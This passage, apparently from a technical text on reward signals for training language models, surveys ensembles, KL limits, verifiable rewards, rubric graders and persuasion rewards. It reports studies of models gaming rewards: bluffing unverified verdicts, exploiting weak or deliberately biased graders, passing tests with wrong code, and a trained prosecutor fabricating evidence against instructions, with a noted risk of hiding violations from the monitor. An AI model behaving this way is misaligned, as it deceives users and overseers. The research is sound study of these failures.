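A developer who can't find every fault in a reward model can try to make the policy rely on it less. One old idea is to use an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. Suppose three reward models score a plain answer 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and a strange answer 4, 1 and −1. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.33 against 1.0, but the plain one ranks higher if the developer uses each answer's lowest score. The disagreement over the strange answer suggests that it is unlike anything in the training data.

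Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help reduce over-optimisation. In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate the exploitation of reward models. If every model in an ensemble has learned from the same comparisons to favour longer answers, they will all score a padded answer highly, and neither the average nor the minimum of their scores will reveal the mistake.

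Robust or pessimistic objectives extend the same idea to a whole set of plausible reward functions. The policy maximises its worst average score:

maximise over policies [ minimum over reward functions in the set (average reward) ].

The result depends heavily on which reward functions are in the set. If the set is too narrow, it may contain nothing close to the true reward. Almost any change will score worse under at least one member of a set that is too wide, so the policy will stay near the base policy. Like an ensemble, the set can't correct a bias that all its members share.

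#### Stopping early and limiting KL divergence

Early stopping and a KL budget, which is a fixed limit on K, don't require a second reward model. However, the reward model's score can't be used to decide where to stop, and training the reward model on more comparisons justifies only a slightly larger budget.

The KL penalty also has less effect early in training than one might expect. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised a reward model's preference for headings, bold text and lists partway through training, then continued for 400 steps with three different weights (1/τ) on the penalty. They fitted the resulting increase in formatting with a curve that rises quickly and levels off.

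| Weight of the penalty | Final increase in formatting | Predicted increase after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The last column is calculated from the fitted curves. The penalty weight made almost no difference to how fast the policy began to change. It did affect where the change levelled off, but quadrupling it only about halved the final increase, whereas the formula for the ideal policy implies a reduction to a quarter. Wang and colleagues suspect that training itself holds the policy back, acting like an additional penalty. A developer who relies on the ideal formula would overestimate how much a stronger penalty helps.

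### Forecasting the effect of a repair

A full training run is an expensive way to discover that a repair has backfired. Wang and colleagues propose a forecast that requires only sample answers from the current policy and their scores under the old and new reward models:

change in a feature ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score).

The covariance is taken across answers to the same prompt, and the constant κ reflects how far training moves the policy. This is the weak-optimisation formula for agreement, applied to a change in the reward. Suppose four answers to a prompt have 0, 10, 20 and 30 bold phrases, and a new reward model changes their scores by −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. The covariance is 1.25, so bold text should become more common, even if nobody intended the new model to reward it.

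For a controlled test, the researchers built eight versions of a reward model that valued headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than the original did, in different combinations. A ninth version, the placebo, was trained in the same way but meant to keep the original preferences. After fixing all their forecasts, the researchers trained six copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each of the nine versions for 200 steps, 54 runs in total. They left two of the eight altered versions out of the main analysis because answers grew until many hit the length limit.

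That left 24 changes to predict. For 20 of them, the forecast gave the same direction for all six policies, and all 20 came out as predicted. The forecast explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length. A rival forecast, based on how much the score drops when one deletes a feature from an answer, explained 50%. It failed mainly on length, where it explained 7%, compared with 84% for the covariance forecast. Answers with more headings also tend to be longer, so a reward for headings encourages length as well. The covariance includes this side effect without anyone having to list it.

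The forecast also worked for ordinary upgrades, which replaced the original reward model with one trained on more data or built on a different network. It correctly predicted all seven consistent directions and explained 66% of the size of the changes, using the value of κ from the earlier runs.

#### Where the forecast fails

Developers most want to know whether a repair will narrow the gap between the reward model's score and true quality. Wang and colleagues estimated true quality with two gold reward models. After 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the six edited reward models by their effect on this gap almost perfectly matched the observed ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that had looked best were mostly among the worst. A short trial run would also have misled a developer, because the observed ranking of the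 edited models reversed, although the three ordinary upgrades kept their order.

The reversal seems to be related to how far a policy moves from its starting point. Policies moved furthest when the edit reduced the reward for headings, which is what a developer does to remove a formatting bias. The later growth in the gap came from outside the five features that the researchers tracked. This looks like bias substitution, but the analysis was exploratory. In a follow-up with equal increases and reductions in the reward for formatting, policies again moved further after a reduction, but those that moved further did not have lower estimated quality.

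The forecast uses the policy's answers at the time of the edit, and those answers change as training continues. When the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 steps, the incentive created by a reduction had doubled under a strong KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. They recommend repeating the calculation during training and tracking K alongside the feature that the repair targets. These results come from one small policy and closely related reward models, so forecasts could stay reliable for a quite different number of steps in a larger system.

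## Tasks whose answers can be checked, and rubrics for those that cannot

The repairs described so far all keep a learned reward model and try to limit the damage it does. When a program can check the answer, developers can use the result of that check as the reward instead. Researchers call this a *verifiable reward*.

### How a program computes the reward

Take a maths problem whose answer, 42, the developer has on file. The policy writes eight solutions, each ending with a final answer in an agreed format. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with 42, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight match. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward of 0.25 from each reward. The correct solutions end up with +0.75 and the wrong ones with −0.25, so training makes the correct ones more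 likely. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.)

For code, the developer supplies test inputs and the output that each should produce:

reward = 1 if the code returns the expected output for every test input, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The tests check that it returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4 and −2 for the list −5, −2. A function that starts with 0 as the largest number so far passes the first test but returns 0 in the second, so it gets no reward.

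When the reward comes from checking a final answer or a program's output, a written test replaces the rater's impression, the label and the reward model's score as the link between the intended goal and the policy. Padding and a confident tone don't affect the reward unless they change that answer or output.

Strong optimisation is then much less dangerous. If a policy solves a problem 30% of the time and the check is perfect, the formula for the ideal policy gives a success rate of 54% at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 5. In the example of raters who slightly preferred agreement, τ = 5 raised agreement with a false belief from 30% to 76%.

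DeepSeek gave similar reasons for avoiding learned reward models when it trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, on reasoning tasks. It had found that policies tend to exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

Liu and colleagues say that training with verifiable rewards is difficult because the policy must explore a large space of answers in which rewards are rare. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time and makes attempts in groups of 16, every attempt will fail in 85% of groups. All the attempts in such a group get the same reward, so none is better than average and the policy learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues also note that these rewards usually measure quality narrowly, leaving out tone, safety and helpfulness. They regard verifiable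 rewards as a complement to human feedback rather than a replacement.

### Both kinds of reward in one model

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the AI company StepFun, describes a language model with 196 billion parameters, trained using both checks by programs and judgements by models. Programs compute the reward for logic problems, code and instructions with checkable constraints. For open-ended requests, the reward is a reward model's estimate of how likely the answer is to beat a fixed reference answer. When the model being trained writes research reports, a language model marks them against a list of criteria. In each round, the team sampled 4,096 answers to reasoning prompts and the same number to prompts about human preferences.

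StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model for text and images, trained on the two kinds of reward in turn. StepFun trained the model for 600 iterations on tasks with checkable answers, then for 300 on open-ended requests, using only prompts without a definite answer. A final 500 iterations returned to checkable tasks and trained the model to combine several parallel attempts. To deal with rare rewards, the team had the model try each checkable problem 24 times in advance and kept only the problems it solved on some attempts but not all.

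In both projects, a language model does some of the checking. A simple text comparison would reject "0.5" if the answer on file were "1/2", whereas a language model can recognise that they are equal. In an experiment with an internal model, StepFun found that model-based checking of science and maths answers led to results 2.0% better on average than a rule-based maths checker. The checker for the smaller model also has to reject correct final answers that rest on faulty reasoning. Using a language model as a checker reintroduces a learned judgement, so the signal is less direct, though it seems to be more accurate. The judgement is also much narrower than "which answer is better?", so length and charm probably influence it less.

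StepFun's training on open-ended tasks guards against the usual faults of learned rewards. The reward model for the larger system penalises length, and answers with invented citations or overconfident claims get no reward. These measures could have side effects like those Lamparth and colleagues found with a length penalty.

### What a passed test leaves open

A checker is still a proxy, because it tests only what someone wrote it to test. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checks whose errors are nearly all in one direction. For example, code that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but code that passes every test may still be wrong in a way the tests don't cover.

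They measured this on answers by two public models, using fuller information about correctness than the checks had. The table gives the results for the smaller model, which has four billion parameters. The public tests are the examples that come with a programming problem. The constraint checks for logic puzzles test only the format and whether each value is allowed. On the olympiad problems, a language model looked for errors in the solutions.

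| Task | Check | Wrong answers that the check rejects (%) | Passing answers that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | public tests | 87.9 | 64.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | public tests | 89.2 | 24.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | public tests | 91.3 | 20.7 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | constraint checks | 34.8 | 73.0 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | a language model | 12.5 | 46.3 |

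In the TACO figures, the tests caught 88% of the wrong programs, yet nearly two thirds of the programs that passed were wrong, because correct programs were rare. Together, these figures imply that only about 6% of all programs were correct. Out of 1,000 programs, about 62 would be correct and 938 wrong, and 113 of the wrong ones would pass. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct when the problems are harder for the model.

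Training can't separate correct programs from wrong ones that pass the tests, because both earn a reward of 1. Suppose that on one problem, 6% of a policy's programs are correct, 11% are wrong but pass, and 83% fail. Strong optimisation eliminates the failures and leaves the ratio of 6 to 11 unchanged, so the trained policy scores 100% although only 35% of its programs are correct, up from 6%. If the policy never finds a correct program for a problem, the same training produces only wrong programs that pass.

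Xu and colleagues propose learning only from failures, by making rejected answers less likely and never directly rewarding an answer for passing. The updates are larger when more answers in the group pass, since discouraging failures helps only if the policy has something better to write. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 answers was correct. The smaller model solved an average of 46.9% of problems before training, 48.9% after ordinary GRPO with the same checks, and 52.9% after the new method. So even one-sided checks helped somewhat as ordinary rewards. However, counting the best of 16 attempts favours policies whose answers vary a lot, and a user usually sees only one answer.

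### When a checkable reward teaches a model to bluff

One-sided checks cause a different problem when the model has to state a verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using puzzles in which the model has to decide whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. The model can write a proof if the statement follows, or list everything that does follow to show that the statement isn't included. A program can check both the proof and the list.

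Suppose the model claims that a statement is provable but writes an invalid proof. The statement may be provable and the proof simply contain a mistake, or the claim may be false and no proof exist. The checker examines only the proof, so it reports "invalid" in both cases. A developer who wants to give partial credit for a correct verdict with a failed proof therefore has to give the same credit for a false claim.

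With code, the problem is harder to avoid. If a model is asked whether a function is correct, it can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm this. Ordinary tests can never confirm the answer "correct". Let b be the reward for answering "correct", which the developer pays without a check, and let r be the reward for a counterexample that works. Let p be the probability that the model's counterexample works when it offers one. On a buggy function, the bluff earns b every time, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p. Honesty earns more on average if

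pr / b > 1.

Before reinforcement learning, one of the coding models in the study gave counterexamples that worked 73.5% of the time. If b and r are both 1, its honest attempts earn 0.735 on average and its bluffs earn 1, so training favours the bluff even though the model's counterexamples usually work. Honest attempts would earn more only if r were at least 1.36 times b.

#### How well the rule predicts the outcome

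Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions covering puzzles, code and school maths. They measured p before training and called a run collapsed if at most 20% of the relevant verdicts were still honest at the end. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In six of the seven conditions, they also found a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed.

When the ratio of pr to b starts just below 1, bluffs earn more reward at first, so honest attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards only valid attempts, so the success rate p rises as training goes on. If pr overtakes b while the model still makes enough honest attempts, honesty recovers. In four runs at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% and later rose to between 68% and 85%.

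A control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better attempts no longer earned higher rewards. Below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, whereas five of the nine matching runs with a checker survived and two ended in between. The average reward alone therefore doesn't explain how a check can keep a model honest.

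Making r very large doesn't work either, because a model trained to say "buggy" more often also says it about correct functions. With r at 3, the two coding models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before reinforcement learning. With r at 2, they did about as well as before.

The same calculation applies to rewards for admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. For a model that is right 70.1% of the time, answering has a higher average score than "I don't know" only if λ is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. A developer who sets a harsher penalty to discourage guessing may end up with a model that says "I don't know" to problems it could have solved.

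#### Paying only for proof

If a program can verify both verdicts, the developer can reward only valid proofs. Puzzle models trained this way stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded unproved claims on purpose, to imitate code, where this solution isn't available. If "correct" earned no reward, a model would have no reason to say it. Within 30 steps of one run that used only buggy functions, a coding model went from recognising 80% of correct functions to recognising none.

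For such cases they suggest giving a large reward for verified answers at first and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. This worked in their tests, but those covered only two puzzle models.

"Bluffing" seems a fair description of what the models did in the puzzle runs. A linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still separate provable from unprovable statements in ten collapsed models, with scores between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. The models therefore still represented the difference internally, though their answers no longer reflected it. No human rater took part in this training, so a model can learn to make claims it can't support even without credulous people rewarding them.

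The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds come from a single run. The comparison of b with pr is simple enough that it probably applies more widely, but the exact threshold depends on details such as how the algorithm scales its rewards.

### Rubrics as a middle case

A medical question rarely has one correct answer that a program could look up, but a doctor could list much of what a good answer should contain. A *rubric* is such a list, written for a particular prompt, with a weight w for each criterion. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. A grader, normally a language model, sets g = 1 for each criterion that describes the answer and g = 0 for the others. The reward is

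[sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of all |w|.

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to mentioning dehydration, 3 to saying when to see a doctor, and −4 to recommending antibiotics without a test, where the negative weight means that an answer earns 4 points by avoiding the error. An answer that mentions dehydration, doesn't say when to see a doctor and doesn't recommend antibiotics scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75.

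With a rubric-based reward, unlike a single overall score, anyone can read the criteria and see which ones an answer met. But the grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and the rubric may omit something that matters.

#### When the grader is wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate these two faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model with seven billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

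In tests before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed with it on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. The panel can be wrong, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

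| Field | Weak grader, start → end (%) | Strong grader, range during training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39 → 65 | 15–21 |
| Science | 63 → 75 | 19–28 |

With the weak grader, most of the new credit late in training was for criteria that, according to the panel, the answers didn't meet. With the strong grader, the share of such credit showed no upward trend. The medical result was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers counted a criterion as unmet only when the panel rejected it unanimously, so the true shares may be higher.

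Part of the rise might occur because an inaccurate grader gives some new credit by mistake at every checkpoint, and these mistakes make up a larger share of new credit once the policy stops improving. But two other results suggest that the policy was also exploiting the weak grader. Its score from that grader kept rising while its score from the panel levelled off. And on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

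The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for criteria with several parts when the answer covered only one part, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might prevent some of these mistakes, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that.

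They did find a way to tell when to stop training without the panel, which can't be done from the grader's score. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much the policy's probability of producing those same answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrank as the policy learned to write answers that fit the rubric. In all four runs the measure followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The match in timing is the more useful result, because two curves that both rise and level off will often correlate well.

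#### When the rubric is incomplete

The strong grader didn't solve the other problem. The researchers asked the three panel models to compare answers from the medical policy trained with that grader against answers from the original model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they weren't.

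The judges also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7, again without the rubric. Only completeness improved.

| Quality | Change after training (points) |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Overall quality fell about twice as much with the weak grader. In science, the policy trained with the strong grader came closest to matching the original model, but it won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

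Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason lies in what the rubrics reward. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Someone writing a rubric can list ten facts that belong in an answer about migraines, but can hardly list everything false or irrelevant that a model might add. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6%, while its results on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

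This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. A direct test would train policies on the same rubrics with more weight on avoiding errors. The judges without the rubric may also have been wrong, since a judge with no checklist can easily miss that an answer has left out an important warning. They were language models too, and may have their own biases about length. The increase in incorrect claims is harder to dismiss, because no reasonable patient wants a more complete answer with more mistakes in it. Each combination of field and grader had only one training run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

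#### A bias planted in the grader

A grader's own biases are hard to study because nobody knows all of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias. They gave answers a bonus for a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. They tried four such features on two sets of tasks.

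In six of the eight settings, a small policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the gap between its scores with and without the bonus widened. The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, because rewarding good answers then made the feature more common too. Reward models can learn shortcuts from the same kind of correlation.

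In the other two settings, the policy didn't learn to exploit the bonus within the training time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature was too rare in its answers at first. A bias in a grader can therefore stay harmless for a while, and a short trial run wouldn't reveal it. The score without the bonus also came from a language model, so it wouldn't reveal any bias that this model had.

### Four signals compared

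Exact checks, rubrics, annotators' preferences and users' ratings differ in both directness and fidelity, and their order is not the same for both. Even an exact check can have low fidelity. For instance, a program could record perfectly whether a listener changed their mind, but a model trained on that reward would learn to persuade whether or not its claims were true.

The entries below assume the goal is a correct and useful answer. They draw on experiments with different tasks and models, so they are rough judgements. The last column describes what tends to happen when a developer optimises a policy hard against the signal.

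| Signal | Directness | Fidelity before training on it | Fidelity under optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | High: a written test and nothing else | Very high for a known final answer, lower for code with few tests | Holds for what the test covers, while faults outside it go unpunished |
| Rubric | Medium: written criteria, then a grader's verdicts | Fairly high with a strong grader, for the qualities on the list | Falls with a weak grader, and even with a strong one, unlisted qualities can get worse |
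| Annotators' preferences | Low: a stranger's impression, a label and a learned score | Moderate, with a pull towards confidence, length and agreement | The score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall |
| Users' ratings | High for satisfaction, low for correctness | Good for whether an answer pleased, poor when the user is mistaken or can't yet see the outcome | Can reward flattery, and manipulation of the users most open to it |

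## Tasks in which the model is rewarded for persuading

Some tasks succeed only when somebody changes their mind. A charity wants a donation, a campaign wants a vote, and a prosecutor wants a conviction. A developer can train a model for such a task by rewarding the change itself:

reward = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the probability that a listener gives to a claim before the conversation, and μ₁ is the probability afterwards. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained small models with a reward of this kind. They define the persuader's payoff as a score for the position that the listener finally takes, and the score is the same whatever the facts are. A true claim and a false one earn equal rewards if they move the listener equally far.

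This reward measures persuasion about as well as one could want. The developer asks the listener the same question before and after the model's attempt to persuade them and calculates the difference, without relying on a third party's impression or a learned score. Harder optimisation should therefore produce a more persuasive model. The risk is that it harms everything else the developer cares about, above all whether listeners end up with true beliefs.

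### How persuasion differs from checkable tasks and ordinary RLHF

Suppose a model has two arguments for a claim and, before training, uses them equally often. The honest argument moves listeners from 50% to 70%, and the other, which includes an invented statistic, moves them from 50% to 80%. The rewards are 0.2 and 0.3, so at τ = 20 the ideal policy uses the argument with the invented statistic 7.4 times as often as the honest one. On a maths problem with an exact check, a wrong answer would earn nothing however convincing it was, so training would make it rarer.

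In ordinary RLHF, developers ask raters for the better answer. Persuading raters of something false is a side effect, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and better-informed raters would reduce it. When the model is rewarded for changing beliefs, a listener who is persuaded of a false claim still gives an accurate measure of persuasion, so the developer has no error to correct. The model may also be assigned a side. If that side is false, the model can earn its reward only by making people believe it, whereas a model that answers questions can win approval by switching to the correct answer.

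In theory, a rational listener who knows how the persuader decides what to reveal would limit the damage. Cheng and You build on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics that assumes such a listener. The listener's average belief after the conversation must equal the belief they started with. If a juror starts out 10% sure of guilt, and a strong case takes him to 80% in one trial out of eight, then the absence of a strong case has to take him to zero in the other seven. The persuader can still gain, because some trials now end in a conviction, but can't raise the average. A model that keeps raising listeners' average belief is therefore either informing people who started out too sceptical or exploiting people who don't discount its arguments enough, and it earns the same reward in both cases.

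### Selecting the replies that change minds

The largest experiment on the subject is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The study measured the effect by comparing their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

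To make models more persuasive, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change. In later conversations, the persuading model generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted change (best-of-n sampling). Choosing the best of 12 moves each reply about 1.6 nats from the base policy, or 11 nats over seven replies.

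They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They tested both methods on two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, that they had tuned only for ordinary chat. The table shows these results and two other comparisons from the study.

| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
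|---|---|---|
| Llama models with the reward model, against without | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models after imitating persuasive conversations, against before | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama with instructions to fabricate, against instructions to give information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. It added an average of only 0.63 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. The loss of accuracy was also small, equal to one more inaccurate claim in every eight conversations at the study's average of 5.6 factual claims per conversation.

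Other comparisons in the data show much larger losses of accuracy. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in how OpenAI had trained them after their initial training on text, and the more persuasive one was far less accurate, though outsiders can't tell which part of the later training was responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues also identified the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, instructions and training. These moved participants by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, against 16.0%.

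The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of persuasion more than its cause. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts and evidence, and instructions to do so made them 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. Under these instructions, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The model probably ran out of true claims when it had to make so many. But participants were no easier to persuade when a model was told to invent its evidence, and once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims did not make a model more persuasive.

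The number of claims can't fully explain the reward model's effect, however. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models, which at that rate accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The study doesn't identify what else the reward model was selecting for.

Reported beliefs may also overstate how much a model trained on this reward persuades people. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in belief, so a developer who measures belief only at the end of a conversation is partly rewarding an effect that fades.

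#### A conflicting result on training methods

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, published in October 2026, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about which kind of training works. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They began with web pages about conspiracy theories, because the model otherwise refused to write persuasive texts. Next they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally they used IPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation, on pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' views more than the other.

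They had 835 participants in the United States read texts on ten political issues. The imitation stage increased the change in attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added a further 0.03, which was not significant. Two differences from the larger study probably matter. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the imitation stage, so they contained little new information. The gain from imitation was also measured against a weak baseline, a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues started from a chat model instructed to persuade.

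Dalmiere and colleagues also found that GPT-4's texts, which they had personalised for each reader, changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. This is puzzling, because other experiments have found that models of this kind persuade people. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis. They also didn't check whether the texts were accurate, so the study provides no evidence on how persuasion relates to truth.

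In a summary of *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that models fine-tuned only on harmless persuasive material can become more likely to persuade on controversial or harmful topics without being asked.

### A prosecutor trained on the juror's belief

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to change the persuader's weights. They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a list of the evidence. The juror is always another language model, which sees only what the prosecutor presents and states a probability of guilt after each of three rounds.

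The prosecutor's reward was

μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score,

where μ₃ is the juror's probability of guilt after the third round, and the format score encourages the model to lay out its reasoning and argument as instructed. The researchers trained two public models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps with GRPO. They used a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and a stubborn one, who started at 10% and had instructions to give weak arguments little weight.

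Against the stubborn juror, the smaller prosecutor's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The juror therefore ended at about 96%, when the largest possible shift was 0.90. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Fabrication appeared in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. The prosecutor's instructions had told it to be honest about what it presented. In one theft trial, it nevertheless produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was in the evidence. (The latest trials in the collection date from 1913.)

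#### Honest strategies also worked

Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutor's methods into 42 strategies, 31 legitimate and 11 illegitimate. Across 8,800 games, they measured which strategies were associated with a higher final belief in the juror, after controlling for differences between cases, models and instructions. Fabrication, misrepresenting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest positive associations, but logical argument and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point) were also associated with larger shifts. These correlations don't prove that any one strategy moved the juror, but they suggest that the model could have earned more reward honestly and that the reward didn't favour doing so.

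Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. When the researchers asked the prosecutor whether a claim it had invented was a fact about the case, it sometimes answered yes, and it became worse at recognising such claims as training went on. They then added training that made it almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but it still used about as many illegitimate strategies as before.

The game also made fabrication unusually effective. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true and had no access to the file, so it was reasonable for it to believe an invented confession. People in the political experiment had no such assurance, and invented evidence did not make them easier to persuade. The rise from one fabrication to six is good evidence of what this reward teaches a model when the listener trusts it and can't check its claims, but not of how a model would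 learn to treat people. The researchers' comparison of repairs gave much the same results when they used a juror from a different family of models.

#### Guidance and penalties

Before reinforcement learning, listing the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prosecutor's instructions reduced use of the forbidden ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. The improvement faded once training on belief shift began. In some transcripts, the model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it in its argument.

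A penalty worked better. The researchers had a model check each game for the 11 forbidden strategies and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. Since a juror can move by at most 0.9, using three forbidden strategies cancels any possible gain. But the penalty applies only once per strategy in each game, so a prosecutor who has invented one piece of evidence loses no more reward by inventing five others. This may be one reason false and distorted claims fell less than coercive language did.

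The best trade-off between honesty and persuasion came from combining the written guidance and the penalty with 614 example transcripts from GPT-5.4-mini that contained no forbidden strategies. After 200 steps, the smaller model used 72% fewer forbidden strategies and its belief shift had risen by 31%. For the larger model, the figures were about 60% and 49%. Without any penalty, the smaller model's belief shift had risen by 76%, so making it more honest still considerably reduced its gain in persuasiveness.

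The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, detected forbidden strategies so they could be penalised, and counted them in the final results. A prosecutor could in principle have learned to hide violations from that model in particular. Human annotators checked 30 transcripts from four model versions, two of which were trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of Qwen's verdicts.

### Debate with an opponent and verified quotations

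Optimising for persuasion can also make judges more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. Two copies of a model, both with access to the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who couldn't see the story chose an answer.

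Human judges picked the correct answer in 88% of debates, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges reached 76%, up from 48%. The researchers made debaters more persuasive mainly by sampling up to 16 arguments and having another model select the one most likely to convince a judge. They never told the selecting model which answer was correct, yet model judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive.

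In the same experiments, a single model, called a consultant, also argued for one answer while the judge could only ask it questions. Persuasion had the opposite effect in this setup, as more persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate. Human judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant, ten percentage points less than with a debate.

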